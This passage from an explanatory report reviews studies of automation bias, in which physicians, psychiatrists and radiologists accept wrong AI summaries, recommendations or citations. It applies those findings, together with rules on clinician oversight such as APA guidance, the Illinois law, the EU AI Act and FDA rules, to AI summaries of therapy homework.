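In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians also judged the sources behind the AI system's answers. The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. It then checks whether it has found enough and, if not, searches up to two more times. A language model, Llama 4 Scout in this experiment, answers the question from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

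Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, where the software had highlighted relevant sentences. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation hadn't mentioned that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

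Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 37 physicians improving, eight staying the same and one doing worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

CORA's answers were correct 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. It therefore made sense for physicians to give more weight to an answer that seemed well supported. But this also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer, as the two measures of appropriate reliance show when split by each physician's own rating of the citations.

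| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Those 15 cases account for most of the correct answers they gave up in the experiment. When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they almost always kept their own.

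The groups in the bottom row are small, so a single decision changes either percentage by about four points. The margins of error run from 17 to 53 per cent with apparent support and from 79 to 100 per cent without it. These ranges are so far apart that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The cause of the difference is harder to establish, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. In that case, the citation influenced them less than the table suggests. The experiment also had no group without citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources and how much from CORA's answers or simply from thinking again. Chanda and colleagues propose a further experiment that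 would pair right and wrong answers with different kinds of evidence, including none.

Still, these physicians had to rate every source, so they had good reason to read them. In the chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues, most people never looked at a citation. The CORA results suggest that sources can mislead even people who read them. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians had trouble telling a passage that established the answer from one that was only about the right disease or drug.

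CORA's sources were medical literature, whereas a therapist's source links lead to what her own client recorded, which should make some checks easier. If a summary states that Elias skipped Friday's worksheet, she can see whether he handed one in and ask him about it. Checking an explanation is more like answering the dermatology questions. If the summary adds that he was avoiding the worksheet and links to an entry about a stressful Friday, the entry is relevant but doesn't establish why he skipped it. A therapist who had correctly assumed that he was busy might drop her explanation, as the physicians gave up their answers.

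### The case for links by default

Wang and colleagues recommend "provenance by default", with permanent links from the summary to the client's entries and an assistant that responds to requests such as "Show me evidence". They add that links help only those who choose to check and have the time.

The strongest evidence for links comes from lay readers. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, recruited 21 people, mostly from a hospital's patient and family council, to answer questions about medical notes and their AI summaries. For half the questions, phrases in the summary linked to passages in the note. Some summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4. On questions about these errors, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5 to 70 per cent. With error-free summaries, the share rose from 75 to 90 per cent, which could be due to chance. People also answered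 faster with links.

The effect on errors is large, even though readers without links also had the full note beside the summary. But each of these questions directed the reader to a place where the summary and the note disagreed. A therapist preparing for a session gets no such hint and has to decide for herself which links to open.

Kambhamettu and colleagues created their links after the summary was written, by asking GPT-4 to pair each claim in it with a passage in the note. They acknowledge that the links may not reflect how the summary was produced. Medical experts reviewed 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct. Another 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong, often because the summary itself contained an error. A reader who follows a wrong link may still discover that the passage contradicts the summary.

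Their design also makes some gaps visible. A claim without a matching passage may have no highlighting, which suggests that nothing in the note supports it. The reader can also hold down a key to highlight every part of the note that the summary covers, so a sentence expressing hopelessness that the summary left out would remain unhighlighted. Ordinary links can't reveal such an omission, because there is no statement to click on. Kambhamettu and colleagues didn't test whether readers notice the unhighlighted sentences.

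Checking every link would take too long for a therapist. The experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note and suggest corrections. Most people could read the note in under two minutes. Links therefore save time only when a therapist uses them to check a few important claims, or when the records are too long to read.

In the CORA decisions where a source seemed to support the system's advice, physicians corrected 93 wrong answers and gave up 15 right ones. As a rough estimate, if people kept responding at the same rates and all errors were equally serious, such advice would do more good than harm as long as it was right in at least 46 per cent of disagreements. In the experiment, it was right in 84 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with the physician. Nobody has such a figure for summaries of therapy homework. Errors also differ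 in seriousness, and wrongly giving up a concern about a client's safety could do great harm.

On balance, the evidence favours providing links by default, because a therapist with little time would probably check even less without them. There is no comparable case for a "verified" label based on similar wording, which could discourage her from opening the link. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when its search found little, and distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that are only about the same subject. Wang and colleagues suggest showing how much evidence supports a broad claim and pointing out missing or conflicting data.

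In the invented week of sleep and mood ratings, for example, the claim that Elias feels worse after short nights could link to all seven days, and the therapist would then see that Thursday was an exception. A link to Wednesday's record alone would also show her real evidence, but it could leave her more confident in the claim than the full week justifies.

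## Whether clinicians catch errors when they review

A therapist who can open every entry behind a summary may still miss its mistakes. The most direct way to test this is to plant errors in AI output, give it to clinicians without pointing the errors out, and see what they do. There is no known experiment of this kind with psychotherapists or psychologists, though one may exist. Researchers have run two such experiments with psychiatrists and several with other physicians. Hospitals have also studied staff working with AI text about real patients, but nobody knew in advance how many errors that text contained.

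### Psychiatrists with wrong summaries and wrong advice

The experiment closest to a therapist's situation used summaries of clinical notes. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and psychiatry residents reviewed the case of an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. For each of four visits, they read the full note and then saw a dashboard with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The summaries of the first two visits included the important information. The other two were padded with irrelevant details, and the third also left out the side effects of the patient's medication and serious stresses in her life. Two of the recommendations went against clinical guidelines, including one to lower the dose of a drug that was helping her.

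The psychiatrists rated each summary from 1 to 5 on its accuracy, its usefulness, how much important information it captured, and how confident they would feel using it. The good summaries averaged 3.60 and the deficient ones 2.95. The psychiatrists noticed a difference, but they rated the deficient summaries near the middle of the scale even though they had just read the full notes. They were much harder on the bad recommendations, which averaged 1.80, compared with 3.37 for the good ones. This may be because psychiatrists learn treatment guidelines but may disagree about which details a summary needs. Maslej and colleagues also suggest that a poor summary may have seemed less harmful because the dashboard also showed Jane's symptom scores and medication.

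The researchers told some participants that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the others that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them, though the text was identical. Participants rated the summaries lower when they believed AI had written them (3.07 against 3.48), but the gap in ratings between good and deficient summaries was almost exactly the same under both labels. Their doubts about AI lowered their ratings without helping them tell good summaries from bad ones. The same could be true of therapists who are sceptical of AI.

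This experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a psychiatrist who rated a deficient summary 3 would have acted on it. Nobody asked participants to name what was missing. Everyone also saw the visits in the same order, with both deficient summaries last.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians in the United States who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose a drug in each of 17 written scenarios. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written it themselves using ratings by five experts on psychiatric drugs. In four of the 12, they recommended a drug that the experts considered a poor choice. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug the experts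 rated best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

| Recommendation | Average score | Confidence in the choice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Right | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Wrong | 0.299 | 3.62 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the score by about 16 per cent, while the small gain from correct ones could easily be due to chance. Clinicians were about equally confident in all three situations, so their confidence did not indicate when the advice had misled them. They also rated the wrong recommendations as almost as helpful as the correct ones (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5).

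Explanations didn't protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. The average was lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation appeared with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it.

Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The most familiar group mostly ignored the advice, even when it was good, and did not make better choices as a result. Greater familiarity was associated with lower scores and higher confidence.

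Scores were low even without advice, which shows that ordinary prescribers often disagree with experts about antidepressants. The tool was also imaginary, and choosing a drug is different from reading about a client's week. Still, wrong output made mental health clinicians' decisions worse.

### Physicians with flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the best-known test with a language model, a randomised trial of 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six invented cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual medical references. The recommendations were sound for 22 of the physicians, but for the other 22 the researchers had inserted serious errors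 into three of the six. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the second group also received sound advice on three cases, the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger. If the errors had no effect on those three cases, the loss on the flawed ones would be about 28 points.

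The physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70 per cent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

The 14-point gap is harder to interpret because the trial had no group working without AI. The first group got useful help on all six cases and the second on only three, so part of the gap may come from the help the second group missed, and only the rest from believing something false. Jacobs and colleagues did include decisions made without advice, and found that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than none. Every physician in the trial had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that this amount didn't fully protect them from AI errors.

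Radiologists showed the same weakness before language models came into clinical use. One of the main studies included in *Augmentation or erosion?* is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

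| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to get an image right despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so it is unclear how many they would have got wrong anyway. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a supervisor who saw only those results couldn't have told which radiologists would resist a wrong suggestion.

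Therapists in the TheraTrack pilot worried that newer colleagues would defer to AI, and the mammography results support that concern. But in psychiatry, Maslej and colleagues found little sign that years of practice affected how well participants distinguished good summaries from bad. Their groups were small, though, and experience may matter more for spotting a tumour than for noticing a gap in a summary after comparing it with the note.

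Clinicians catch many errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that computers had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, so they apparently rejected it in the rest. But in about 10 per cent of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment.

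A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning helps. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Some of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a coloured traffic light and a rating for each recommendation. Three other language models had produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

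The cues reminded physicians to be careful, but they also gave them evidence that the advice was wrong when three other models rated it low. So the physicians may have done better without getting better at checking. Similar software could compare each statement in a therapy summary with the records and mark the doubtful ones. But a green light beside a wrong statement might discourage a therapist from checking it, much like a "verified" label.

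### Reviewing AI text about real patients

The researchers in these experiments knew where the errors were, but in ordinary work a clinician gets a text that may contain several errors or none. Three American hospital systems have studied how staff handle such text about real patients.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone in New York, one written by the patient's doctors and the other by a tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents, who weren't told which was which, had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary. Eight attending physicians (senior hospital doctors), who also weren't told, then read the record and compared each pair of edited summaries.

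The residents changed 31.5 per cent of the AI text and 44.8 per cent of the doctors' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. The AI drafts probably were more complete, since the attending physicians judged the edited AI summaries to be more complete. But the percentages also depend on length. The AI drafts were about 25 per cent longer, and the number of characters changed didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of draft.

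The attending physicians also judged which version was freer of false statements. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference. They preferred the version that began as a doctor's draft in 52, usually by a small margin, and the one that began as AI text in 19. They blamed many of the errors in the AI versions on awkward wording and events in the wrong order. All the errors they noticed had remained after a resident reviewed and edited the text.

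Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now. The study doesn't show that residents checked the AI drafts less carefully, because nobody counted the errors before editing. The AI drafts may have had more errors to begin with, and residents may have caught the same share of them as in the other drafts. Residents may also have missed more errors under the three-minute limit than they would on a normal working day.

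NYU Langone has since had the tool's supplier link every fact in an AI draft to the clinical note it came from. The models in the study could take in only a limited amount of text, so the tool wrote summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital planned a randomised trial of how the tool affects the quality of notes and the time they take. Until someone runs such a comparison, it is unclear whether the links reduce the number of errors clinicians miss.

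For ten weeks in 2025, Stanford tried a similar tool in daily use. Every morning, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an emailed AI summary of each patient's stay, which they could use or ignore. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the final summary included AI text for 57 per cent of 384 discharges.

Physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 of the AI summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88, some potential for mild harm in 11, and probable moderate harm in one. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) explains that this last summary correctly noted the patient's switch from antibiotics by drip to tablets. It left out that the patient had already finished the course of treatment, and that the tablets were to prevent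 infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have concluded that the patient was still being treated for the first infection. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so clinicians can disagree about how much risk an error poses even after one of them has caught it.

These reports show that physicians catch many errors, including omissions. They can't show how many errors physicians missed, because unnoticed errors weren't counted. The sample was also uneven, since physicians commented on 88 of the 219 summaries they had used but only 12 of the 165 they hadn't. They may have rejected some of the unused summaries because they were bad.

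One of the Stanford physicians, April Liang, found the tool most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One summary mentioned an anaemia she hadn't been fully aware of. A summary is most useful to a clinician who doesn't know the patient's history, but that clinician is also the least able to notice a mistake. Therapists usually know their clients much better, but they don't know what happened in the week the summary covers.

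In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke tested Scout, a tool that searches a patient's records, answers questions and links each claim to its source. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each did a task, such as preparing a case for cancer specialists to discuss, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and only the normal record system for the other five. A senior physician who knew the patients scored the results without knowing which ones were done with Scout.

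The work took about six minutes with Scout and nearly ten without it. Results produced with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 10, and the scores for accuracy and relevance differed by no more than 0.2. So people can save time without losing quality, at least when they are told to verify the answers, as these participants were.

But the trial doesn't show that participants caught Scout's errors, because there may have been few to catch. Gao and colleagues checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, from outputs about five patients, and four were wrong. With an error rate that low, someone who accepted every answer would also have scored well. Some of the errors came from an old note that a newer one contradicted, so the source link would open a real passage that supports the claim. Likewise, a summary might state that Elias sleeps badly and link to an entry from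 October, though he wrote in November that he was sleeping well again. His therapist would find the mistake only if she read the later entry.

The Duke trial included only two physicians working in behavioural health, too few to draw separate conclusions about that group. In a wider pilot of Scout, psychiatry had more users than any other specialty (31 of 213), so mental health staff evidently want such tools.

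Staff at both Stanford and Duke misjudged how the tools affected their work. Stanford's physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed they saved at most about three. The researchers think that checking and revising a draft felt easier than writing one. Participants at Duke believed they had done slightly worse with Scout, but the evaluators disagreed. Therapists may likewise misjudge how thoroughly they have checked a summary.

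### Why clinicians skip checks

Time pressure is the most obvious reason clinicians miss errors. The AI drafts at NYU Langone averaged 282 words, or about 14 sentences of 20 words. A resident with three minutes had about 13 seconds to check and correct each sentence. Van Zyl cites reviews from 2025 that found automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. According to epocrates, the Stanford researchers warned that the time saved with AI could turn into pressure to see more patients. A therapist who fills that time with another client will have no more time for checking than before.

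A run of correct output gives people less reason to check the next one. After ten correct suggestions, the radiologists in the mammography experiment had good reason to expect an eleventh. Therapists would have a similar experience with a tool that made one serious mistake every few months, and they might have stopped opening the records by the time it made one.

Polished prose can also hide a mistake. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". William Small, who led the NYU Langone study, told Becker's Hospital Review that errors slip through because it is "easy to just copy and paste". A clinician who drafts her own summary has to work out what happened and in what order, and may notice that something doesn't fit. When she gets a finished paragraph, that work seems to have been done already.

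Finding the passage also takes effort. *Black Box Warning* describes accepting automated output as the easiest option, and quotes aviation research suggesting that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Source links reduce this effort, but Chanda and colleagues found that physicians' resistance to wrong answers fell from 92 to 35 per cent when a citation seemed to support the answer.

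The registration for the trial with 44 physicians lists further reasons, including fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed (via MedPath), and diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else is checking (via Veeva). A therapist may assume that the software company has tested the summaries, while the company assumes that therapists will review them. The researchers listed these as likely causes before the trial, which didn't test them separately.

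None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others constant, but two of the causes can't be necessary. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so that no model could build up a record of being right, yet wrong recommendations still lowered clinicians' scores. In the experiment by Maslej and colleagues, participants had just read the full note, so they didn't have to search for a passage, yet they gave deficient summaries middling ratings. A therapist who has plenty of time and a link beside every sentence could still accept a poor summary because she doesn't recognise what is wrong with it.

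### When skipping a check is reasonable

Leaving some statements unchecked can be the best use of a therapist's limited time. If summaries are usually right and most mistakes do little damage, checking everything would waste time she could spend on her clients.

This argument can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* the chance that the therapist would recognise the error if she checked, *h* the harm if she acts on the wrong statement, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

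*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

In an invented example, a summary gives Elias's average sleep. There is a 2 per cent chance that the figure is wrong, his therapist would notice the error nine times out of ten if she checked, and a wrong figure would waste two minutes of the session. Checking would save about two seconds on average, so a 20-second check isn't worthwhile. The summary in this example also gives work stress as the cause of his low mood. Such explanations are wrong 30 per cent of the time, she would recognise half of the errors, and a wrong explanation would waste 20 minutes. Checking would save three minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile.

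The reasoning works for the sleep figure because the therapist has a fair idea of all four numbers, but often she doesn't. She can learn *p* only by checking, so a therapist who has stopped checking is relying on an old estimate or a guess. An old estimate may no longer hold if the company changes the model, or if she takes on a client who writes in another language or leaves half the worksheets blank. She could keep it up to date by checking a few random statements, including ones that look fine.

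The harm is also hard to estimate before the therapist reads the records, because a summary that leaves out a journal entry expressing hopelessness makes the stakes look low. The comparison doesn't cover such omissions, since it starts from a statement she could check.

Rare errors also add up. A therapist who reads 20 summaries a week for 45 weeks reads 900 a year. If 1 per cent of them leave out something serious, that makes nine serious omissions a year. Selective checking makes sense for a step count or a list of completed worksheets, but not for signs of suicidal thoughts or violence at home, where no amount of time saved makes up for a missed warning.

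A therapist saves time by checking less, but the client bears most of the harm from a mistake. A therapist who considers only the effects on herself will check too little, even if all her estimates are correct.

Finally, *d* may fall over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of them before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If a similar loss occurred in therapy, a therapist who had relied on summaries for years might be less able to spot an error when checking a claim against a client's journal.

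### From physicians to therapists

Radiologists reading images, physicians making diagnoses and psychiatrists choosing drugs have all shown a tendency to follow wrong AI output, and psychotherapists probably share it. Many are probably less prepared than the physicians with 20 hours of AI training, since van Zyl reports that most psychologists have a limited understanding of how these tools work and have learned about them mainly from the media and advertising.

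Therapists may catch fewer errors than physicians do. A diagnostic case has an accepted answer, and a test result may contradict bad advice. But if a summary misreads why Elias skipped a worksheet, his records may contain nothing that contradicts it. The results from Maslej and colleagues are consistent with this, because psychiatrists were much better at recognising advice that broke a guideline than a summary that left out important information.

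More people also read hospital summaries. A physician signs a discharge summary, and another doctor later relies on it and may question it. The therapist may be the only person who reads the summary of Elias's week, with nobody to review her reading of it as the attending physicians reviewed the residents' edits.

However, a therapist can ask the client, whereas the physicians in these experiments had only a written case or, for the residents at NYU Langone, the patient's record. If the therapist tells Elias that he seems to have slept badly because of work, he can answer that his neighbours' party kept him awake. Therapy also usually continues the following week, so they have another chance to correct a misunderstanding, while a patient with a wrong discharge summary has already gone home.

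Some clients agree with their therapist out of politeness or because a neat explanation appeals to them, so an open question such as "What was going on last week?" is a better check than reading out the summary's conclusion. Even then, Elias can correct only what comes up in the session.

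## Clinician oversight: control, responsibility and rules

Therapists do most of the checking of AI summaries. Clinician oversight is their power and duty to review, correct or reject a summary before it affects a client's care. An employer can create the duty with one line in a policy, but therapists' power to carry it out depends on which records they can open, how much time they have, and what they are allowed to change.

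### What a review requires

In November 2026 the American Psychological Association (APA) released a guide for organisations that introduce AI into people's work. *Deploying AI into workplaces* (Gavazzi, 2026) summarises the guide's warning that, under poor conditions, human reviewers approve AI output without properly checking it. Reviewers need enough time and expertise, information that doesn't come from the AI tool, and the authority to overrule it without penalty.

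For an AI summary, independent information means the client's own journal entries, worksheets and readings. The therapist needs clinical expertise to judge whether an entry supports an explanation, and technical expertise to know which records the software passes on. Authority means she can edit the summary, delete it or leave it unopened.

A therapist can sign off on an AI summary without the time, access or authority to check and correct it. Suppose a clinic's software won't close Elias's file until his therapist clicks "reviewed". She has two minutes before her next client, she can't open the app that holds his journal, and she can comment on the summary but not edit it. She clicks anyway, and the log records her name and the time, as it would if she had read every entry. If the summary left out a passage where Elias sounded hopeless, the next clinician to read it may trust it more because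 a therapist approved it.

Permission to edit the summaries may not be enough either. If the clinic ranks therapists by how quickly they close files, the time they spend on corrections counts against them.

### Trust with a "hand on the wheel"

Kuang and colleagues interviewed 18 therapists for about an hour each and found that they cared a great deal about control. All 18 practised in the United States, and 14 had ten years of experience or less. Four used AI for clinical documentation and six used it to create homework, but the study doesn't list summaries of clients' homework among their uses.

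Kuang and colleagues describe a "hand on the wheel" rule. Therapists trusted AI when they could guide it with their prompts, review what it wrote, and delete the result. One explained, "I trust myself to be a good prompter," and added that she knew her own boundaries. Another trusted a note-taking tool because he could delete the session transcript, and would distrust it if the company removed that option.

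Controlling how data is stored or deleted is different from controlling whether a summary is accurate. Deleting a transcript protects the client's privacy, but it doesn't make the note accurate or help the therapist notice a mistake in it. A therapist could have full control over where a summary is stored and still approve a false statement about why Elias felt low.

Trust also depended on the task. The therapists were comfortable using AI to brainstorm or draft homework, where they could easily correct a mistake. They were much warier of using it for case conceptualisation, the work of understanding a client's problems, their causes and their context. One therapist didn't ask ChatGPT what was going wrong for her clients, and said, "I rely on people for that." Another used AI for brainstorming but didn't want it to record sessions, because she didn't fully understand how such a system gathered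 and stored information.

Participants trusted other people's use of AI less than their own. One therapist who taught students had good experiences with AI notes but worried that trainees would never learn to write notes themselves. Half of the participants worried that clients might become too immersed in AI advice. Many thought supervision and education could make AI safer for clients or junior colleagues to use.

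AI summaries don't fall clearly on either side of these boundaries. Kuang and colleagues list documentation as a low-stakes task in one place and official clinical documentation as a high-stakes task in another. Listing the worksheets Elias completed is close to administration, but saying that work stress caused his low mood is a small piece of case conceptualisation. A therapist who would never ask AI to conceptualise a case might accept that statement because it arrived in a summary.

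The boundary was also less firm in practice. In one of the study's examples of brainstorming, a therapist asked the AI for three paragraphs of case conceptualisation for a client with three anxiety symptoms. The client may have been hypothetical, but this is the kind of thinking that other therapists reserved for people.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. They think the therapist must keep the authority to interpret the client's material, not just to correct the summary. If she only edits the summary's explanation of Elias's week, she may end up with a better-worded version of one she would never have reached herself.

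### Confidence in one's own oversight

Wang and colleagues also thought that when therapists in the TheraTrack pilot trusted the software, they were often trusting their own oversight of it. Their confidence in that oversight can be as badly calibrated as trust in the software itself. Kuang and colleagues distinguish actual control from perceived control, and point out that careful prompting doesn't guarantee actual control. An AI reply that agrees with the therapist may feel like confirmation even if her own question shaped it.

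The therapists interviewed had some reason to trust themselves more than trainees or clients, since they had more training. But the reasons they gave were mostly about knowing their limits and protecting confidential information. No quoted therapist cited a record of finding errors, and the interviews didn't test anyone's ability to find them. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong advice hardly changed clinicians' confidence in their choices.

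A therapist gets poor feedback from ordinary work on how well she checks AI summaries. She remembers the errors she caught but usually never hears about the ones she missed, so she thinks her record is better than it is. A clinic could give her better feedback by having her check practice summaries about invented clients. If she predicts that she will catch eight of ten planted errors but catches five, she has overestimated her oversight, at least for errors of that kind. If four of the five she missed were omissions, she also knows to spend more of her time reading entries the summary doesn't mention.

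Some clinicians doubt their ability to judge AI output. For *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 mental health professionals and used the results to design a survey, which 278 people completed. Seven interviewees mentioned the need to check AI output, and four described transcripts that were inaccurate or missed key details. In the survey, 56.8 per cent had concerns about accuracy.

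Even so, 43.5 per cent of respondents used AI every day for at least one of nine administrative or support tasks, which included looking up research and getting emotional support for themselves. Only 12.9 per cent used it daily to prepare administrative documents. The survey had no item on summarising clients' homework.

Of the respondents, 33.1 per cent used AI daily for tasks classed in the survey as client-facing, which were chatting with clients, transcribing sessions and translating. Those who said they were not confident in judging AI output had lower odds of such use, with an odds ratio of 0.24 (margin of error 0.14 to 0.43). At that ratio, if half of the other respondents used AI this way every day, about 19 per cent of the less confident respondents would do so.

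This could reflect good judgment, with clinicians holding back from tasks they don't feel able to oversee. But the survey recorded confidence and use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Doubt may discourage use, or daily use may raise confidence without making clinicians any better at spotting errors. Nobody tested whether the confident clinicians were better judges. Training could also affect both confidence and use, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for training or any other difference between respondents.

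For administrative and support tasks, there was no clear association (odds ratio 1.12, margin of error 0.55 to 2.28). A homework summary, which the therapist reads alone, may be more like these tasks than like chatting with a client. If so, a lack of confidence may do little to stop therapists from using summaries.

The respondents were also a convenience sample. Johnson and colleagues recruited them through university posters, social media, newsletters and direct contact with clinics, and offered a prize draw. People interested in AI were probably more likely to take part. Women made up 58.1 per cent of the sample, compared with 80.6 per cent of Australian psychologists. The percentages therefore describe only these respondents, not the profession.

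Still, the survey suggests that not everyone draws the same boundaries as the American interviewees. Of the 106 respondents who had used AI for formal diagnosis, 48 rated it better than a human. Ratings for treatment planning were less favourable, with 39.2 per cent of users rating AI as better and 31.9 per cent as worse.

Workplace rules varied too. Of the respondents, 23.7 per cent described the rules for administrative work as unclear. For use during sessions, 22.3 per cent reported a strict ban and 16.2 per cent said the rules were unclear. One counsellor knew many people who used AI privately in a workplace that had never clearly encouraged it. People who use AI this way may have nobody to tell when it makes a serious mistake.

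### Rules for therapists and rules for software

Professional guidance and therapy laws mostly govern what the therapist does, while product rules govern how a company designs its software. Neither specifically covers summaries of therapy homework.

The APA's *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025) is for psychologists who provide health care. It covers AI tools for documentation, so it also covers summaries of client records. *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice* (Talbot, 2025), an article on a software company's website, lists human oversight, validation of tools, privacy, safeguards against bias and openness with clients among the guidance's main points. The guidance treats AI as support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

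It is advice, however, and counsellors and social workers have their own professional bodies. The standards in the APA's Ethics Code carry more weight, because the APA's ethics committee, or a licensing board that adopts the code, can open a case against a psychologist. A draft revision from APA (2024) has separate sections on informed consent and technology. It was still a draft in August 2026, according to the programme for *Ethics Committee Presents*, a set of APA convention sessions.

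Illinois has gone further and regulates AI in therapy by state law. Kuang and colleagues report that an August 2025 law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, prohibits using AI to provide psychotherapy or make clinical decisions, but allows "administrative and supplementary support" under a provider's oversight. The law applies to licensed professionals and to anyone offering therapy in the state. Supplementary support includes preparing client records and therapy notes, and the professional remains fully responsible for the output.

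This law would probably allow a list of Elias's completed worksheets, but other parts of a summary are less certain. The Act's examples of permitted support include analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, subject to a professional's review, but a summary is useful to Elias's therapist only if it can be linked to him. The Act also forbids professionals to let AI detect emotions or mental states. That might cover a sentence inferring stress from his heart rate, though a sentence reporting that he called himself "overwhelmed" seems safer.

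Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the articles come close to the conditions in the APA's workplace guide, although neither sets a minimum time for review.

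The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would probably not apply to an ordinary text summary. They could apply if the software counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it inferred emotions from bodily data such as heart rate. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many of these duties, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them. A clinic would have to check which duties already apply to its software.

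In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. Federal law exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets several conditions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Developers must meet this condition, which matters most for software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Software that only organises Elias's entries into a summary may fall outside device regulation even without this exemption. Software that analyses signals from a sensor can't use the exemption, which could matter for a tool that interprets readings from his watch.

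The FDA's test concerns what the software allows therapists to do, so a product with a clear link behind every recommendation might pass even if therapists never have time to open the links.

### What clients are told and may refuse

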